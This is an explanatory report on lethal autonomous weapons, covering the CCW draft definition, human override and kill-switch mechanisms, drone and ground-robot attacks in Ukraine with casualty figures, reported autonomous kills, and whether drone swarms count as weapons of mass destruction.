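# Human override and kill switches in lethal autonomous weapons, and how destructive these weapons can be

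## What autonomous weapons are and what it means to override one

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets by itself. Campaigners and newspapers often call such weapons killer robots, although few look like robots. Navies have relied on one type, the radar-guided gun that shoots down incoming missiles, since the early 1980s. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the international lawyer Sari (2026) observes that armed forces have so far used automated weapons mostly against missiles and aircraft, in places with few civilians. He expects machine learning and better sensors to widen the range of both targets and places.

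That prospect raises the questions of how much such weapons could destroy and whether a person could stop them in time. Answering either requires knowing what the weapon does by itself and what people still do.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

States discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A group of government experts has worked for years on a definition. Its June 2026 draft, which Sari reproduces, defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that combines one or more weapons with technical components and can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operating the system". Engaging a target means using force against it.

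Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, who chaired the experts, told delegates preparing the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that the experts had adopted their final report, which includes a definition, by consensus on 4 September 2026. The definition is not yet law. In November the treaty's parties gave themselves two more years to work out an instrument, but no mandate to negotiate a binding one, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

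The definition depends on what a weapon can do. Shortly before the adoption, in den Bosch told delegates that the words "is capable of" apply to everything after them, according to a machine-generated United Nations transcript. On that reading, a gun with an automatic mode meets the definition even if its owner insists that soldiers always fire it by hand. The experts had considered but did not adopt versions based on a weapon's design purpose or primary function.

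A weapon can also meet the definition when a person has set its targets in general terms. In den Bosch distinguished between a particular formation that military personnel have picked out and a class of targets within which the weapon finds its own. Only the formation counts as a human choice of target. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive that governs American autonomous weapons, makes the same distinction, counting a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific target group but not a particular model of tank.

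An autonomous weapon does not have to kill anyone or use artificial intelligence to meet the definition. The draft in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' working document of December 2025, includes systems that only damage objects. Radar and a few fixed rules are enough for a system to qualify, and Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) also says that artificial intelligence is not required.

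The verbs in the definition have been hard to settle. In November 2024 the experts wrote "identify and/or select, and engage". The Congressional Research Service (2025) quotes this wording but warns that no definition is universally accepted. The chair dropped "identify" in May 2025, and it returned in December. A state can narrow the category by adding a verb, because fewer machines perform all the required steps alone. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the law of armed conflict, urged states not to narrow the definition in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Sari thinks the useful question is who does which part of the identifying, not which verbs to use, because people always do part of it when they write the description that the machine matches things against.

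Several neighbouring technologies fall outside:

- With a remotely piloted drone, a person watches the video, picks the target and releases the weapon. The drone may fly itself between waypoints, but that has no bearing on who chooses what to hit.
- Decision-support software produces recommendations and no physical effect. Sari's examples include Project Maven, an American program that detects and classifies objects in video and satellite images, and Habsora, an Israeli one that reportedly cross-checks phone and location data to propose targets. At least one human decision stands between the software and the explosion, though he warns that the decision can dwindle to a confirmation.
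- A guided missile fired at a chosen target only improves its own aim. If the crew widens the settings so that the missile may strike anything of a given type within an area, it starts to become an autonomous weapon.
- A landmine reacts to whatever sets it off and compares nothing, and states regulate it under separate rules.

### One attack from start to finish

Suppose an army launches a loitering munition to find armoured vehicles. The munition is a drone that carries a warhead, circles over an area, and destroys itself by diving onto a target.

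People do much of their work before launch. In NATO's procedure for planned attacks, as Sari describes it, political leaders approve the kinds of target, analysts develop candidates, reviewers check whether each is a lawful military objective, and planners rank those that pass. For an autonomous weapon, people have to do some of this for a class of objects instead of a single one. They write a target profile (the features the sensors should look for) and set an area and a time limit. They have time to think at this point, but they do not know which vehicles the munition will meet.

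Until someone activates the weapon, anyone in charge can prevent the attack by not launching it, which requires no radio link.

The munition searches the area with its sensors. An operator can call it back or move it elsewhere only with a working link, meaning the radio, satellite or cable connection used to monitor and command the weapon.

When the sensors detect something, the software identifies it by comparing it with the profile. A match shows that the object has the right features, but not that the law allows an attack on it. Whether an attack is lawful can change within hours. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carried soldiers for a while and then went back to carrying civilians. An operator who sees the image may notice what the profile leaves out.

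The software then selects a target. If three vehicles match, it ranks them and chooses one. A designer who wants a human to approve or veto the attack would naturally put that step here, after the weapon has found a specific target and before it uses force. Sari explains that a weapon without this step attacks on the basis of the match alone.

During the attack itself, an operator has only seconds to intervene. The operator may be able to make a munition pull out of its dive while it is still steering, but cannot stop a bullet once it has been fired.

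The last step is assessment, which checks whether the attack worked. A munition that destroys itself in the attack cannot do this, so another sensor or a person must. A gun with ammunition left goes straight from assessment to the next search. A person who was too late to stop the first attack may still prevent the second, and this is much of the value of an override on a weapon that can attack repeatedly.

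### Three positions for the human

People can stand in three places relative to this sequence.

With approval per attack, a person must authorise each attack before the weapon can carry it out. Many writers call this having a human in the loop. Strictly speaking, a weapon that always needs this approval is not autonomous, and the American term for it is semi-autonomous.

A weapon with supervised autonomy (a human on the loop) attacks by itself while a person watches and can veto the attack. The U.S. Department of Defense requires that the operator of such a weapon be able to intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", but it doesn't specify a time limit or a number of casualties.

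People can control a weapon before launch by setting limits on what it may do. The GGE on LAWS lists limits on the types of target, the duration, the area, and the number of attacks the weapon may make on its own. Under the American directive, a weapon that cannot finish within the time and area its commander intended must break off or ask an operator for further input. States disagree about how far such limits can replace supervision. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that In den Bosch asked them whether control must be direct while the weapon selects and attacks targets, or whether people can sometimes exercise it beforehand.

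One weapon can combine these arrangements. A ship's gun may have a fixed sector of sky and a sailor watching it.

Labels such as "on the loop" cause confusion because authors define them differently. *Warfare* (2026), an introductory entry, equates "on the loop" with semi-autonomous, giving the example of a self-aiming rifle whose target a human has selected, whereas the Pentagon classes a weapon that a human only supervises as autonomous. *Warfare* also concludes that a sentry gun is still fully autonomous if its commander can turn it off, since it selects and engages targets by itself. That seems right, although an off switch does change how much harm the gun may do before it stops.

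If a weapon that needs approval for each attack receives no command from its operator, it does not attack, whereas a weapon under supervised autonomy goes ahead. The operator may be too distracted or overloaded to send a command, or jamming may block the radio signal.

Requiring a human to approve each attack also limits the number of attacks. If a careful decision takes one minute, one operator can authorise at most sixty attacks an hour, and fifty operators can authorise three thousand, however many drones they have. Without this requirement, the limit is the number of drones that work and reach a target. Cheap weapons therefore become a mass threat much more easily when nobody has to attend to each one.

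The American targeting doctrine of April 2026, which Bloomberg reporters reviewed, contrasts present practice, in which a human initiates actions, with future systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, but American policy has not traditionally required this. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a think-tank analysis of the 2012 version of the Pentagon's autonomous weapons directive, found neither a ban on autonomous weapons nor a human-in-the-loop rule. The definitions may change again, since President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive on 5 June 2026, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves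 AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

### The vocabulary of stopping

An override is any human action that changes or stops what an activated autonomous weapon is doing, such as sending it to a different area or ordering it to hold fire. Refusing to approve an attack is not an override, because the attack has not begun.

An abort command is an override signal that cancels an attack in progress but leaves the weapon usable. The munition pulls up and goes back to circling. A kill switch ends the weapon's ability to attack altogether, and can be triggered by a person or by a preset condition, such as a timer running out. An operator may hesitate longer to sacrifice the weapon than to postpone its use. Official documents often use other terms. The American directive describes operators who "override", "terminate engagements" and "deactivate" functions, but doesn't use "abort command" or "kill switch".

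Munitions can also destroy or disable themselves in three ways. In self-destruction, the munition explodes. In self-neutralisation, a built-in device disables it. In self-deactivation, a part it needs, such as a battery, runs out. Self-destruction leaves no intact warhead for a child to find, but the explosion could harm people below. Self-deactivation avoids an explosion but leaves the explosive on the ground.

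None of these automatic mechanisms requires a person to notice that something has gone wrong. In their December 2025 draft, the experts nevertheless wrote that states should ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in a timely manner "and/or" fit it with one of the mechanisms. A munition with a timer and no radio would satisfy the literal wording, even though no one could stop it before the timer ran out.

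### Five systems, and what is known about them

- The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that defends ships at close range, in service with the US Navy since 1980. It searches, evaluates threats, tracks, fires and checks the result without operator input during the engagement, and nobody seriously disputes this. Britain argued in 2018 that the gun only detects what its controller has specified and does not truly select, which is a dispute about the word.
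- The Harop is an Israeli loitering munition. Its maker advertises an operator who chooses the target on video and can call off the dive, and also an ability to home in on radar signals. Outsiders can seldom tell which was in use in a given strike. The older Harpy, which people often confuse with it, is a clearer case: Sari describes it searching an area for radar emissions, comparing them with a stored library and attacking any match without further confirmation.
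- The SGR-A1 is a fixed sentry gun developed for South Korea's border with the North. That it detects and tracks people automatically is well known. Some accounts describe a mode in which it also fires automatically, while its manufacturer has said that a human must give the order. Published material does not settle which is right.
- A small drone with automatic terminal guidance steers itself over the last stretch onto a target that its pilot has marked, even if jamming cuts the link. Under the American directive this is semi-autonomous as long as the operator keeps the choice of target. A seller's claim of "AI targeting" may mean no more than that.
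- An armed ground robot is a wheeled or tracked vehicle carrying a gun. Many can drive part of a route alone, while the models that armies have shown in public generally fire under remote control. A claim that one of them is autonomous needs evidence about the gun, and a film of the vehicle avoiding a ditch is no such evidence.

Even official documents can claim more about a weapon's autonomy than has been proven. A United Nations panel wrote that the Turkish-made Kargu-2 loitering munition, reportedly used in Libya in 2020, had a true "fire, forget and find" capability. Many people have cited the case as the beginning of fully autonomous attacks. Sari argues that the panel's account, even if accurate, does not establish that the munition carried out the whole target selection process on board.

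### What an assessor has to ask

The order matters, because the possible harm determines how good the means of stopping it must be.

1. Can the weapon, in any of its modes, identify, select and attack by itself? If not, it is a remotely controlled or guided weapon and the usual analysis applies.
2. How much can one weapon destroy, and how many can its owner launch together?
3. How long would it take from the first wrong attack until the weapons cease attacking (the stop time), and how much harm fits into that interval?
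4. Does a person approve each attack, supervise with a veto, or only set limits beforehand?
5. Which stop mechanisms does the weapon have, and what does it do when the link fails?
6. Can the operator notice the error, understand it and act before the stop comes too late?
7. Has anyone tested the override under realistic conditions, with jamming and with several weapons going wrong at once?
8. What do law and military policy require of this weapon, and does it comply?

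## What armed drones and ground robots have done so far

Any estimate of what autonomous weapons could destroy has to start from what armed drones and robots have already destroyed. Most of the numbers come from the war in Ukraine, where the Russian and Ukrainian governments do much of the counting and both have reasons to want high numbers. Most of the drones there are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers using the camera feed, usually until they hit something and explode.

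### Production

Ukraine's National Security and Defence Council claimed in January 2026 that more than 160 companies could together make over 8 million FPV drones a year (*Ukraine is capable of producing 8 million FPV drones per year*, 2026). That is their capacity, and they may make fewer. In November, Yegor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, said Ukraine planned to make 8 to 9 million in 2026, not counting bombers and interceptors (UA.News, *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year*, 2026). His figure is a plan, so it doesn't confirm that the factories reached their capacity.

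Drone deliveries would be better evidence. In October, Ukraine's defence ministry announced that deliveries had grown almost 3.7 times, and orders 5.5 times, compared with the same period of 2025, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026* (2026). Readers can't calculate the number of drones from these ratios without the 2025 figures.

Russia's first deputy prime minister, Denis Manturov, told the newspaper *Kommersant* that Russian manufacturers can make more than 15,000 FPV drones a day, about as many as they made in a month in 2023. *Rémületes hírt közölt Oroszország* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business daily Világgazdaság, calculates that this rate would produce 5.5 million drones a year if sustained every day. Manturov was describing capacity rather than actual output, and he had an obvious interest in impressing the enemy. Still, both governments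 claim that their industries make millions of armed drones a year.

### Hits on Russian forces

Ukrainian drones struck more than 1 million verified targets between January and mid-July 2026, according to Ukrainian defence ministry figures reported in *Ukrainian drone units strike over 1 million targets since start of 2026* (Hodunova, 2026). The monthly total rose from 105,800 in January to 200,218 in June. The ministry said drones carried out about 90% of all strikes on Russian targets and killed or seriously wounded 193,500 Russian soldiers.

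The targets hit include vehicles, command posts, jamming equipment and other drones as well as soldiers, so the 90% is not a share of casualties. Dividing total hits by total casualties gives roughly five hits for every soldier killed or seriously wounded. The security council's January statement gives a figure closer to a share of casualties, attributing about 60% of Russian losses to FPV drones alone. These figures cover only Russian losses, not Ukrainian soldiers killed by Russian drones.

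The ministry buys the drones and wants to show that they work. The soldiers who report the hits also benefit from them. *Defence Forces have struck more than 800,000 enemy targets with drones* (2026) describes how they earn points for each confirmed hit and exchange the points for drones, electronic warfare equipment and spare parts. The need for confirmation probably makes the records more reliable than ordinary battlefield claims. But the same armed forces verify the hits, and a unit that needs new drones has a reason to describe a damaged truck as destroyed.

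It is harder to establish how many drones fail to reach a target, because the ministry's totals count hits and not launches. At 8 million a year, Ukraine would have made about 4.3 million FPV drones in the first six and a half months of 2026, or roughly four for every verified hit. This ratio is not a failure rate, because the factories may have made fewer drones than they could, units keep some in reserve or send several against one tank, and other types of drone also score hits.

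The same calculation gives about 22 FPV drones for every Russian soldier the ministry counts as killed or seriously wounded. Assuming one death per drone would therefore give a total higher than even the ministry's count, which it has a strong incentive to inflate.

### Civilians killed by short-range drones

The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, which neither sells drones nor supplies an army, counts civilian casualties. It publishes minimum figures that rise as it verifies more cases. Its monthly update, *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (UN Ukraine, 2026), reported 274 civilians killed and 1,763 injured by all weapons in May 2026. A month later, UN Ukraine had raised those figures to 282 and 1,794.

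The mission counts short-range drones, including FPV drones, separately from the long-range ones Russia launches at distant cities. Its figures appear in Global Issues' *Short-range drone attacks deepen crisis on Ukrainian frontlines* (2025), Reuters' *UN reports jump in Ukraine civilian toll driven by drone attacks* (2026) and Frontliner's *The drone sees its target*.

| Period | Civilians killed by short-range drones | Injured | Reported by |
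|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 to April 2025 | 395 | 2,635 | Global Issues |
| January to June 2025 | 218 | 1,511 | Reuters |
| January to June 2026 | 418 | 2,437 | Reuters |
| July 2026 | 111 | 710 | Frontliner |

Short-range drones killed more civilians in the first half of 2026 than in the first three years of the war. July was the worst month on record for this weapon. Other weapons still cause most civilian casualties. Short-range drones accounted for about 30% of the civilians killed or injured in the first half of 2026. In October their share was 19%, almost the same as that of glide bombs, while long-range missiles and drones caused more than half, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *At least 372 civilians killed in Russian attacks on Ukraine in Oct* (2026). Close to the front, short-range drones cause most civilian deaths and injuries, according to the UN Human Rights Monitoring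 Mission in Ukraine's *Civilian Casualties Soar in Ukraine in the First Half of 2026* (2026).

The count is less complete on the Russian side of the front. For October, Russian authorities reported that all weapons killed at least 90 people in occupied territory, while the mission had confirmed 12 deaths there. Blick's *Diese Uno-Bilanz zu getöteten Zivilisten ist schockierend* (2026) explains that the mission could not check the Russian figure because it has no access. In the mission's count up to April 2025, 89% of casualties from short-range drones were in territory that Ukraine controls, and the lack of access may explain some of that imbalance.

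A human override can protect people from a weapon's mistakes, but not from an operator who means to hit them. The pilot of an FPV drone normally watches the target throughout the attack and can turn away. People near the front told UN monitors that they felt hunted while they shopped, cycled or walked their dogs. Ukrinform's *Russian drones deliberately target civilians in frontline areas*, a Ukrainian news agency's account of the mission's report, presents the attacks as intentional. Both governments deny targeting civilians. If even some of the attacks were intentional, those pilots could have turned away and chose not to.

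### What ground robots have done

By late 2023, aerial drones had made driving near the front so dangerous that Ukrainian forces began experimenting with ground robots. At first, the robots carried food and ammunition forward and brought the wounded back (Kirichenko, 2026, *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026*).

The number of missions has grown fast. In April 2026 President Zelensky claimed more than 22,000 in three months, according to *‘Robots don’t bleed’* (Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, 2026). By August ground robots were carrying out more than 25,000 in a single month, according to *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* by UNITED24 Media, an outlet with links to the Ukrainian government. Neither figure is a count of attacks. The August figure includes supply runs and evacuations as well as combat. Zelensky's also covers aerial drones, and he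 was praising the use of machines in place of soldiers in dangerous areas.

Attacks are a smaller part of the record:

- In December 2024 Ukrainian units attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, in the Kharkiv region, with ground vehicles carrying machine guns and without infantry. Antena 3's *Imagini în premieré*, a Romanian broadcaster's report, attributes this to the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group.
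- In the summer of 2025 a Ukrainian brigade sent four robots, each with more than 60 pounds of explosives, against a bunker that its infantry had twice failed to take. One blew up the entrance and a second stopped in front of it, whereupon the soldiers inside surrendered with a message on a piece of cardboard, according to the brigade's account in TAG24's *Ukraine launches over 100 attacks on warfront using ground robots*.
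- In late 2025 a single robot with a machine gun reportedly held a position for 45 days. Soldiers serviced and reloaded it every 48 hours.
- By April 2026 the unit behind the bunker attack, NC-13, claimed more than 100 robot attacks, the larger ones with five or six explosive robots at once alongside others that carried guns.
- In July 2026 another Ukrainian regiment attacked with robots carrying heavy machine guns while aerial drones scouted and directed fire. A Russian soldier ran for a building and an aerial drone hit him. The regiment says that all its ground robots came back.
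- In November 2026 Ukraine sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines without any soldiers, and Russian drones defeated them, as Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, reported.

Most of these accounts come from the units involved, which are proud of their machines and compete for equipment. Kottasová and colleagues warn that one unit's claim to be the first to take prisoners without using infantry is hard to corroborate. The unit's commander told them that it took the position "without a single shot being fired", but a robot had exploded at the entrance.

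As far as the accounts show, the robots were remotely controlled. A pilot miles behind the front ran the bunker attack, and Kirichenko calls the robot that held its position for 45 days remote-controlled. Attacking "with zero soldiers" keeps Ukraine's people away from enemy fire, but somebody may still be driving every vehicle and firing its weapons, so the November attack is not by itself evidence of autonomy.

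The robots' military value is also uncertain. Robert Tollast, a land warfare specialist at the Royal United Services Institute in London, expects ground robots to struggle to hold territory, as tanks do without infantry. One robot did hold a position for 45 days, which is some evidence against his view. But the 28 robots that Russian drones stopped support it, or at least suggest that large numbers alone do not get armed machines across a battlefield that the enemy watches from the air.

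### Claims of attacks without human approval

A person steered the weapon in almost every case described so far. A few reports claim that a machine chose its own target, and their quality varies considerably.

The UN panel's 2021 report on Libya describes what the Kargu-2 munition could do, but doesn't establish whether it chose its own target in any particular attack there in 2020. To find out, an investigator would need the munition's settings, its stored data or testimony from the people who launched it.

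**Eastern Ukraine, 2024.** On 10 June 2026 New Scientist reported that fully autonomous drones had killed soldiers for the first time. The claim came from Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, the head of a drone manufacturer, whom Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) describes as a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry. By his account, soldiers launched ten small drones towards an area near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in a setting called Terminator mode. The drones flew there, searched with onboard software and attacked whatever they found. They had no link to an operator and sent back no video. Crews then flew piloted drones over the area and found, in his words, a couple of soldiers and one truck.

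No one has published footage or other proof of the attack itself, as the Ukrainian news report *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів* (24 Канал) notes. Kokhanovskyy inferred the kills from what the later flight found, which is weak evidence because artillery or a piloted drone could have killed the same soldiers on such a heavily contested stretch of front. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). Kokhanovskyy also has an interest in the matter, since he is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones and wants Ukraine to relax its rule that a person must take the final decision, as Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) notes.

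If the account is true, nobody could have overridden the drones after launch. The only human control would have been choosing the area, and anyone who entered it would have been a target.

**Automatic terminal guidance** is much better established and much less autonomous. In November 2025 a Ukrainian FPV drone lost its link to its operator while flying towards what was probably a Russian tank, and guided itself the rest of the way. A person had chosen the tank, according to Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026), by a specialist in weapons technology. Danylo Polozhukho, a major in a Ukrainian drone regiment, told journalists that his soldiers use systems that lock onto a target and fly the last metres alone, but none that select targets without an operator. Once such a drone loses its link, the operator can no longer cancel the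 choice of target.

**Zaporizhzhia, 2026.** On 6 July a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. The New York Times investigated and concluded that an experimental artificial intelligence system had guided the drone. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the evidence, which came from Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators who had examined the wreckage:

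- The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator.
- The drone that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, and none of them was transmitting radio signals.
- The drones contained a Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars and can analyse video on board.
- Nobody had encrypted the computer's memory. Investigators found terrain images that the drone could use to stay on course, and code that, they said, showed which kinds of object it would recognise and attack.

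The Ukrainian experts believe that an operator sent the drone towards the gas station and that its software was meant to pick the final target there, such as a propane tank.

The missing antenna and the radio silence are good evidence that nobody was steering, but weaker evidence of automatic target selection, because a drone with no antenna could also fly to a fixed point and explode. The computer is inconclusive too, since the same model runs civilian robots. Most of the case for automatic target selection therefore rests on the code, and the people who described the code belong to a country at war with Russia. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its product, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, but it couldn't say what they had been doing. The journalists saw and photographed the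 wreckage of two such drones, but the wreckage of the one that killed the three people does not appear in the Times article.

The drone also missed, The Insider reported, failing to get around a building beside the gas station and exploding nearby. So it is uncertain whether the software selected any target on that flight, or whether the three people died because the drone could not steer well enough. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies nonetheless calls this the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system causing civilian deaths. That description seems fair, as long as readers don't take it to mean that the software selected those three people as targets.

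It is also unclear whether the drone meets the definition of an autonomous weapon. Meduza calls it fully autonomous, whereas Salon calls the targeting a less comprehensive form of autonomy because people had picked the gas station. If the gas station was the target, the software only chose where to hit it. If the target was a propane tank, the software would have found one member of a class by itself, which is the case the government experts' definition describes. Either way, the people on the ground were in equal danger, and no operator could have sent an abort command because the drone had no antenna.

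**Other Russian weapons.** Ukrainian analysts who took apart the Russian V2U drone found a similar computer, and the versions they recovered in late 2025 had no external communications equipment. Salon concludes that Russia had configured the drone to select and attack targets alone. A Ukrainian general, Vladyslav Klochkov, makes a similar claim about the MS001, a version of the long-range Shahed drone, in Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of November 2026, reports that Russian drones and missiles lock onto targets automatically and carry on after losing their link. It cites Ukrainian intelligence for the stronger claim that some also search for and choose targets. Wreckage can support claims about what a weapon was able to do,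 but reconstructing what happened on a particular flight is much harder.

Ukraine's own practice is not entirely clear either. Officially, it does not field weapons that select and attack targets without people. But according to Meduza, Mykhailo Fedorov, who was defence minister until July 2026, said that Ukrainian forces were testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently. This is consistent with the official position only if testing a weapon against a real enemy doesn't count as fielding it. Meduza adds that nobody has reported deaths from those tests.

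### How much of the killing people controlled

People have directly controlled nearly all attacks by armed drones and ground robots so far. In Ukraine, about five reported deaths came from attacks in which software may have chosen the target: three civilians in Zaporizhzhia and a couple of soldiers in the 2024 test. Over half a year, the Ukrainian ministry counted 193,500 Russians killed or seriously wounded by drones. According to Salon, a small percentage of the millions of drones used by Russia and Ukraine have autonomous functions, and most of those functions help with navigation or the final approach.

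The true number of autonomous killings could be higher. A drone without a link leaves no operator's log or video, according to Small Wars Journal, so its attacks are easy to miss and deny. But even a hundred times as many deaths would be well under 1% of the ministry's total.

The Ukrainian record is therefore of piloted weapons, and it shows that drones can cause casualties on a very large scale while people choose the targets. June's 200,218 hits come to about 278 an hour. Even with five drones launched for every hit, fewer than twenty-five people on duty at a time could approve every launch if each decision took one minute. Real decisions require knowledge of the local situation and often take longer, but approval alone probably doesn't limit the number of attacks today. Steering is probably a bigger limit, because a pilot can fly only one FPV drone at a time.

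Requiring human approval may not keep cheap weapons from reaching a mass scale, because software that flies the drones and leaves the decision to a person could already raise the number of attacks considerably. Approval becomes a tighter limit when many weapons arrive at once. If a thousand drones found targets within the same ten minutes, a hundred people would each have to make one decision a minute without a pause, and an army short of people would be tempted to drop the approval requirement.

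Multiplying the Ukrainian hit rate by a larger number of autonomous drones would not give a reliable estimate of the damage they could do, because skilled pilots produced that rate, mostly against soldiers and equipment along a front that both armies watch constantly. The evidence so far on how well autonomous drones perform consists of one unconfirmed test and one drone that missed a gas station. They might do better than piloted drones where jamming cuts the pilot's link, and worse where the software has to tell a soldier from a farmer or find its way around a building. Civilians in a city would be easier to hit than soldiers who expect drones and have nets and jammers.

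## Comparing autonomous swarms with weapons of mass destruction

Drones that choose their own targets have killed very few people so far, but several writers argue that a large enough swarm of them (a group of drones that coordinate towards a shared objective) would be a weapon of mass destruction (WMD). Whether they are right depends on how many people such a swarm could kill and on the definition of WMD, which differs between governments.

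### What the term covers

In the late 1940s the United Nations' Commission for Conventional Armaments discussed which weapons counted as weapons of mass destruction. Franklin Lindsay, an American adviser, proposed anything that could kill and destroy "on the scale of a plague, a flood, a famine or an earthquake", according to TIME's *Apocalypse, Up-to-Date*. The definition the commission adopted in 1948 instead covers atomic explosives, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon with "characteristics comparable in destructive effect to those of the atomic bomb" or the other listed weapons. The Mexican lawyer Viveros Álvarez, in *Drone Swarms as Weapons of Mass Destruction*, quotes a 1977 resolution that repeats this definition almost word for word. A 2017 UN General Assembly resolution still refers to it.

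A swarm could qualify only as one of the future weapons. The definition sets no number of deaths and doesn't specify which of the listed weapons a new weapon must match. Zachary Kallenborn, a consultant who specialises in drone swarms and WMD terrorism, thinks this makes the definition useless for classifying weapons. Ricin is on the list because it is a toxin, and an assassin used a pellet of it to kill one man, the Bulgarian dissident Georgi Markov. Kallenborn (2020) argues in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* that if a weapon only has to match that attack, every handgun is a WMD.

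Viveros Álvarez looks for a stricter standard in dissenting opinions at the International Court of Justice. In a 1996 dissent, Judge Shahabuddeen objected to nuclear weapons partly because a single use could "kill millions". No chemical attack has killed nearly that many people, and dissents are not binding. Viveros Álvarez concedes that there is no agreed threshold of destruction.

American definitions are broader and more numerous. Seth Carus found twenty in use within the US government alone, which Kallenborn sorts into six groups. Some are based on the type of weapon and vary in whether they include radiological weapons and high explosives. Others are based on the effect, and a few of these include cyberattacks that cause massive disruption.

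Criminal law sets one of the lowest thresholds for a weapon of mass destruction. Title 18 of the U.S. Code includes any "destructive device", such as a bomb, grenade or mine, as well as chemical, biological and radiological weapons. The definition doesn't require any deaths, and a single small bomb can qualify. A federal jury convicted Dzhokhar Tsarnaev of using a weapon of mass destruction in the 2013 Boston Marathon attack, where two home-made bombs killed three people. One drone carrying a bomb would presumably qualify too, so the U.S. definition doesn't help in judging how destructive a swarm could be.

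### How many people these weapons have killed

According to Kallenborn, the atomic bomb that the United States dropped on Hiroshima killed about 20,000 soldiers and between 70,000 and 126,000 civilians, or 90,000 to 146,000 people in total. He gives a range of 39,000 to 80,000 deaths for Nagasaki. Iraq's chemical attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja in March 1988 killed far fewer people, with most estimates between 3,200 and 5,000.

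Biological weapons are harder to represent with one case. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States. An accidental release of anthrax from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 killed at least 66 people, and some estimates put the toll at about 100. Estimates of deaths from Japan's germ attacks on China before and during the Second World War run into the hundreds of thousands, but the records are very incomplete.

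Weapons generally accepted as WMD have killed from five people to more than 100,000 in a single episode. Comparing swarms with "WMD" is therefore vague about how destructive they are unless the writer specifies which weapon.

When reading predictions about swarms, it also matters whether they count casualties or deaths, and whether they describe what a weapon could do in theory or what it is likely to do in practice. Casualties include the injured, so although chemical weapons caused more than 1.3 million casualties in the First World War, they caused only about 90,000 deaths. William Cohen, a former US defence secretary, once held up a bag of sugar to show how little anthrax could kill half of Washington if someone dispersed it properly. But Kallenborn points out that chemical and biological weapons rarely reach their theoretical toll, because wind, temperature and humidity make them less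 effective. Forecasts about swarms probably overstate the harm in a similar way.

### Kallenborn's argument from scale and error

Since the definitions differ, Kallenborn asks why governments separate WMD from other weapons. He finds that WMD can kill on a very large scale, that they kill civilians and soldiers alike, and that they work by unusual means such as disease, poison and radiation. He then checks whether swarms share these properties.

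He limits his claim to armed swarms that both move and choose targets by themselves. If people choose the targets, he sees no moral difference between a swarm and any other long-range munition. Mobility matters to him because it makes a weapon harder to keep away from civilians. He writes that an automatic gun on the Antarctic ice threatens almost nobody, but on wheels it could drive into a research station.

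Kallenborn argues that an attacker can keep adding drones until the swarm passes any given threshold. His article for the Modern War Institute cites Intel's flights of 100 drones together in 2016 and 2,018 in 2018. His rule of thumb is that a swarm becomes a candidate weapon of mass destruction at 1,000 drones, each carrying a small explosive. He admits in *In Defense of 'WMD'* that the number is somewhat arbitrary and that whether a particular swarm could cause mass destruction is a separate question.

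Intel's displays show that software can coordinate thousands of drones in a prepared space where nobody is trying to stop them, but not that the same number could find and kill people. Enough rifles would also pass any threshold, so Kallenborn has to explain why a thousand drones count as one weapon and a thousand rifles don't. His best answer is that the drones share information and act together, whereas each rifle needs a separate person to aim it.

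He argues that software cannot reliably tell a farmer with a rake from a soldier with a rifle. Even if it correctly identifies a rifle, the person holding it may not be a legitimate target, because farmers own rifles and a wounded soldier may be protected from attack. Smoke, rain and shadows make identification harder. Unlike separate drones, drones in a swarm communicate, so if one wrongly labels civilian vehicles as military transports, it can pass the mistake on to all the others. Viveros Álvarez gives the example of a drone that mistakes a school bus for a target, leading the rest of the swarm to attack several school buses.

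This seems to me the most distinctive part of the case for calling swarms WMD.

A hundred drones with the same software may all misjudge targets in the same way, whereas soldiers make different mistakes and some hold their fire.

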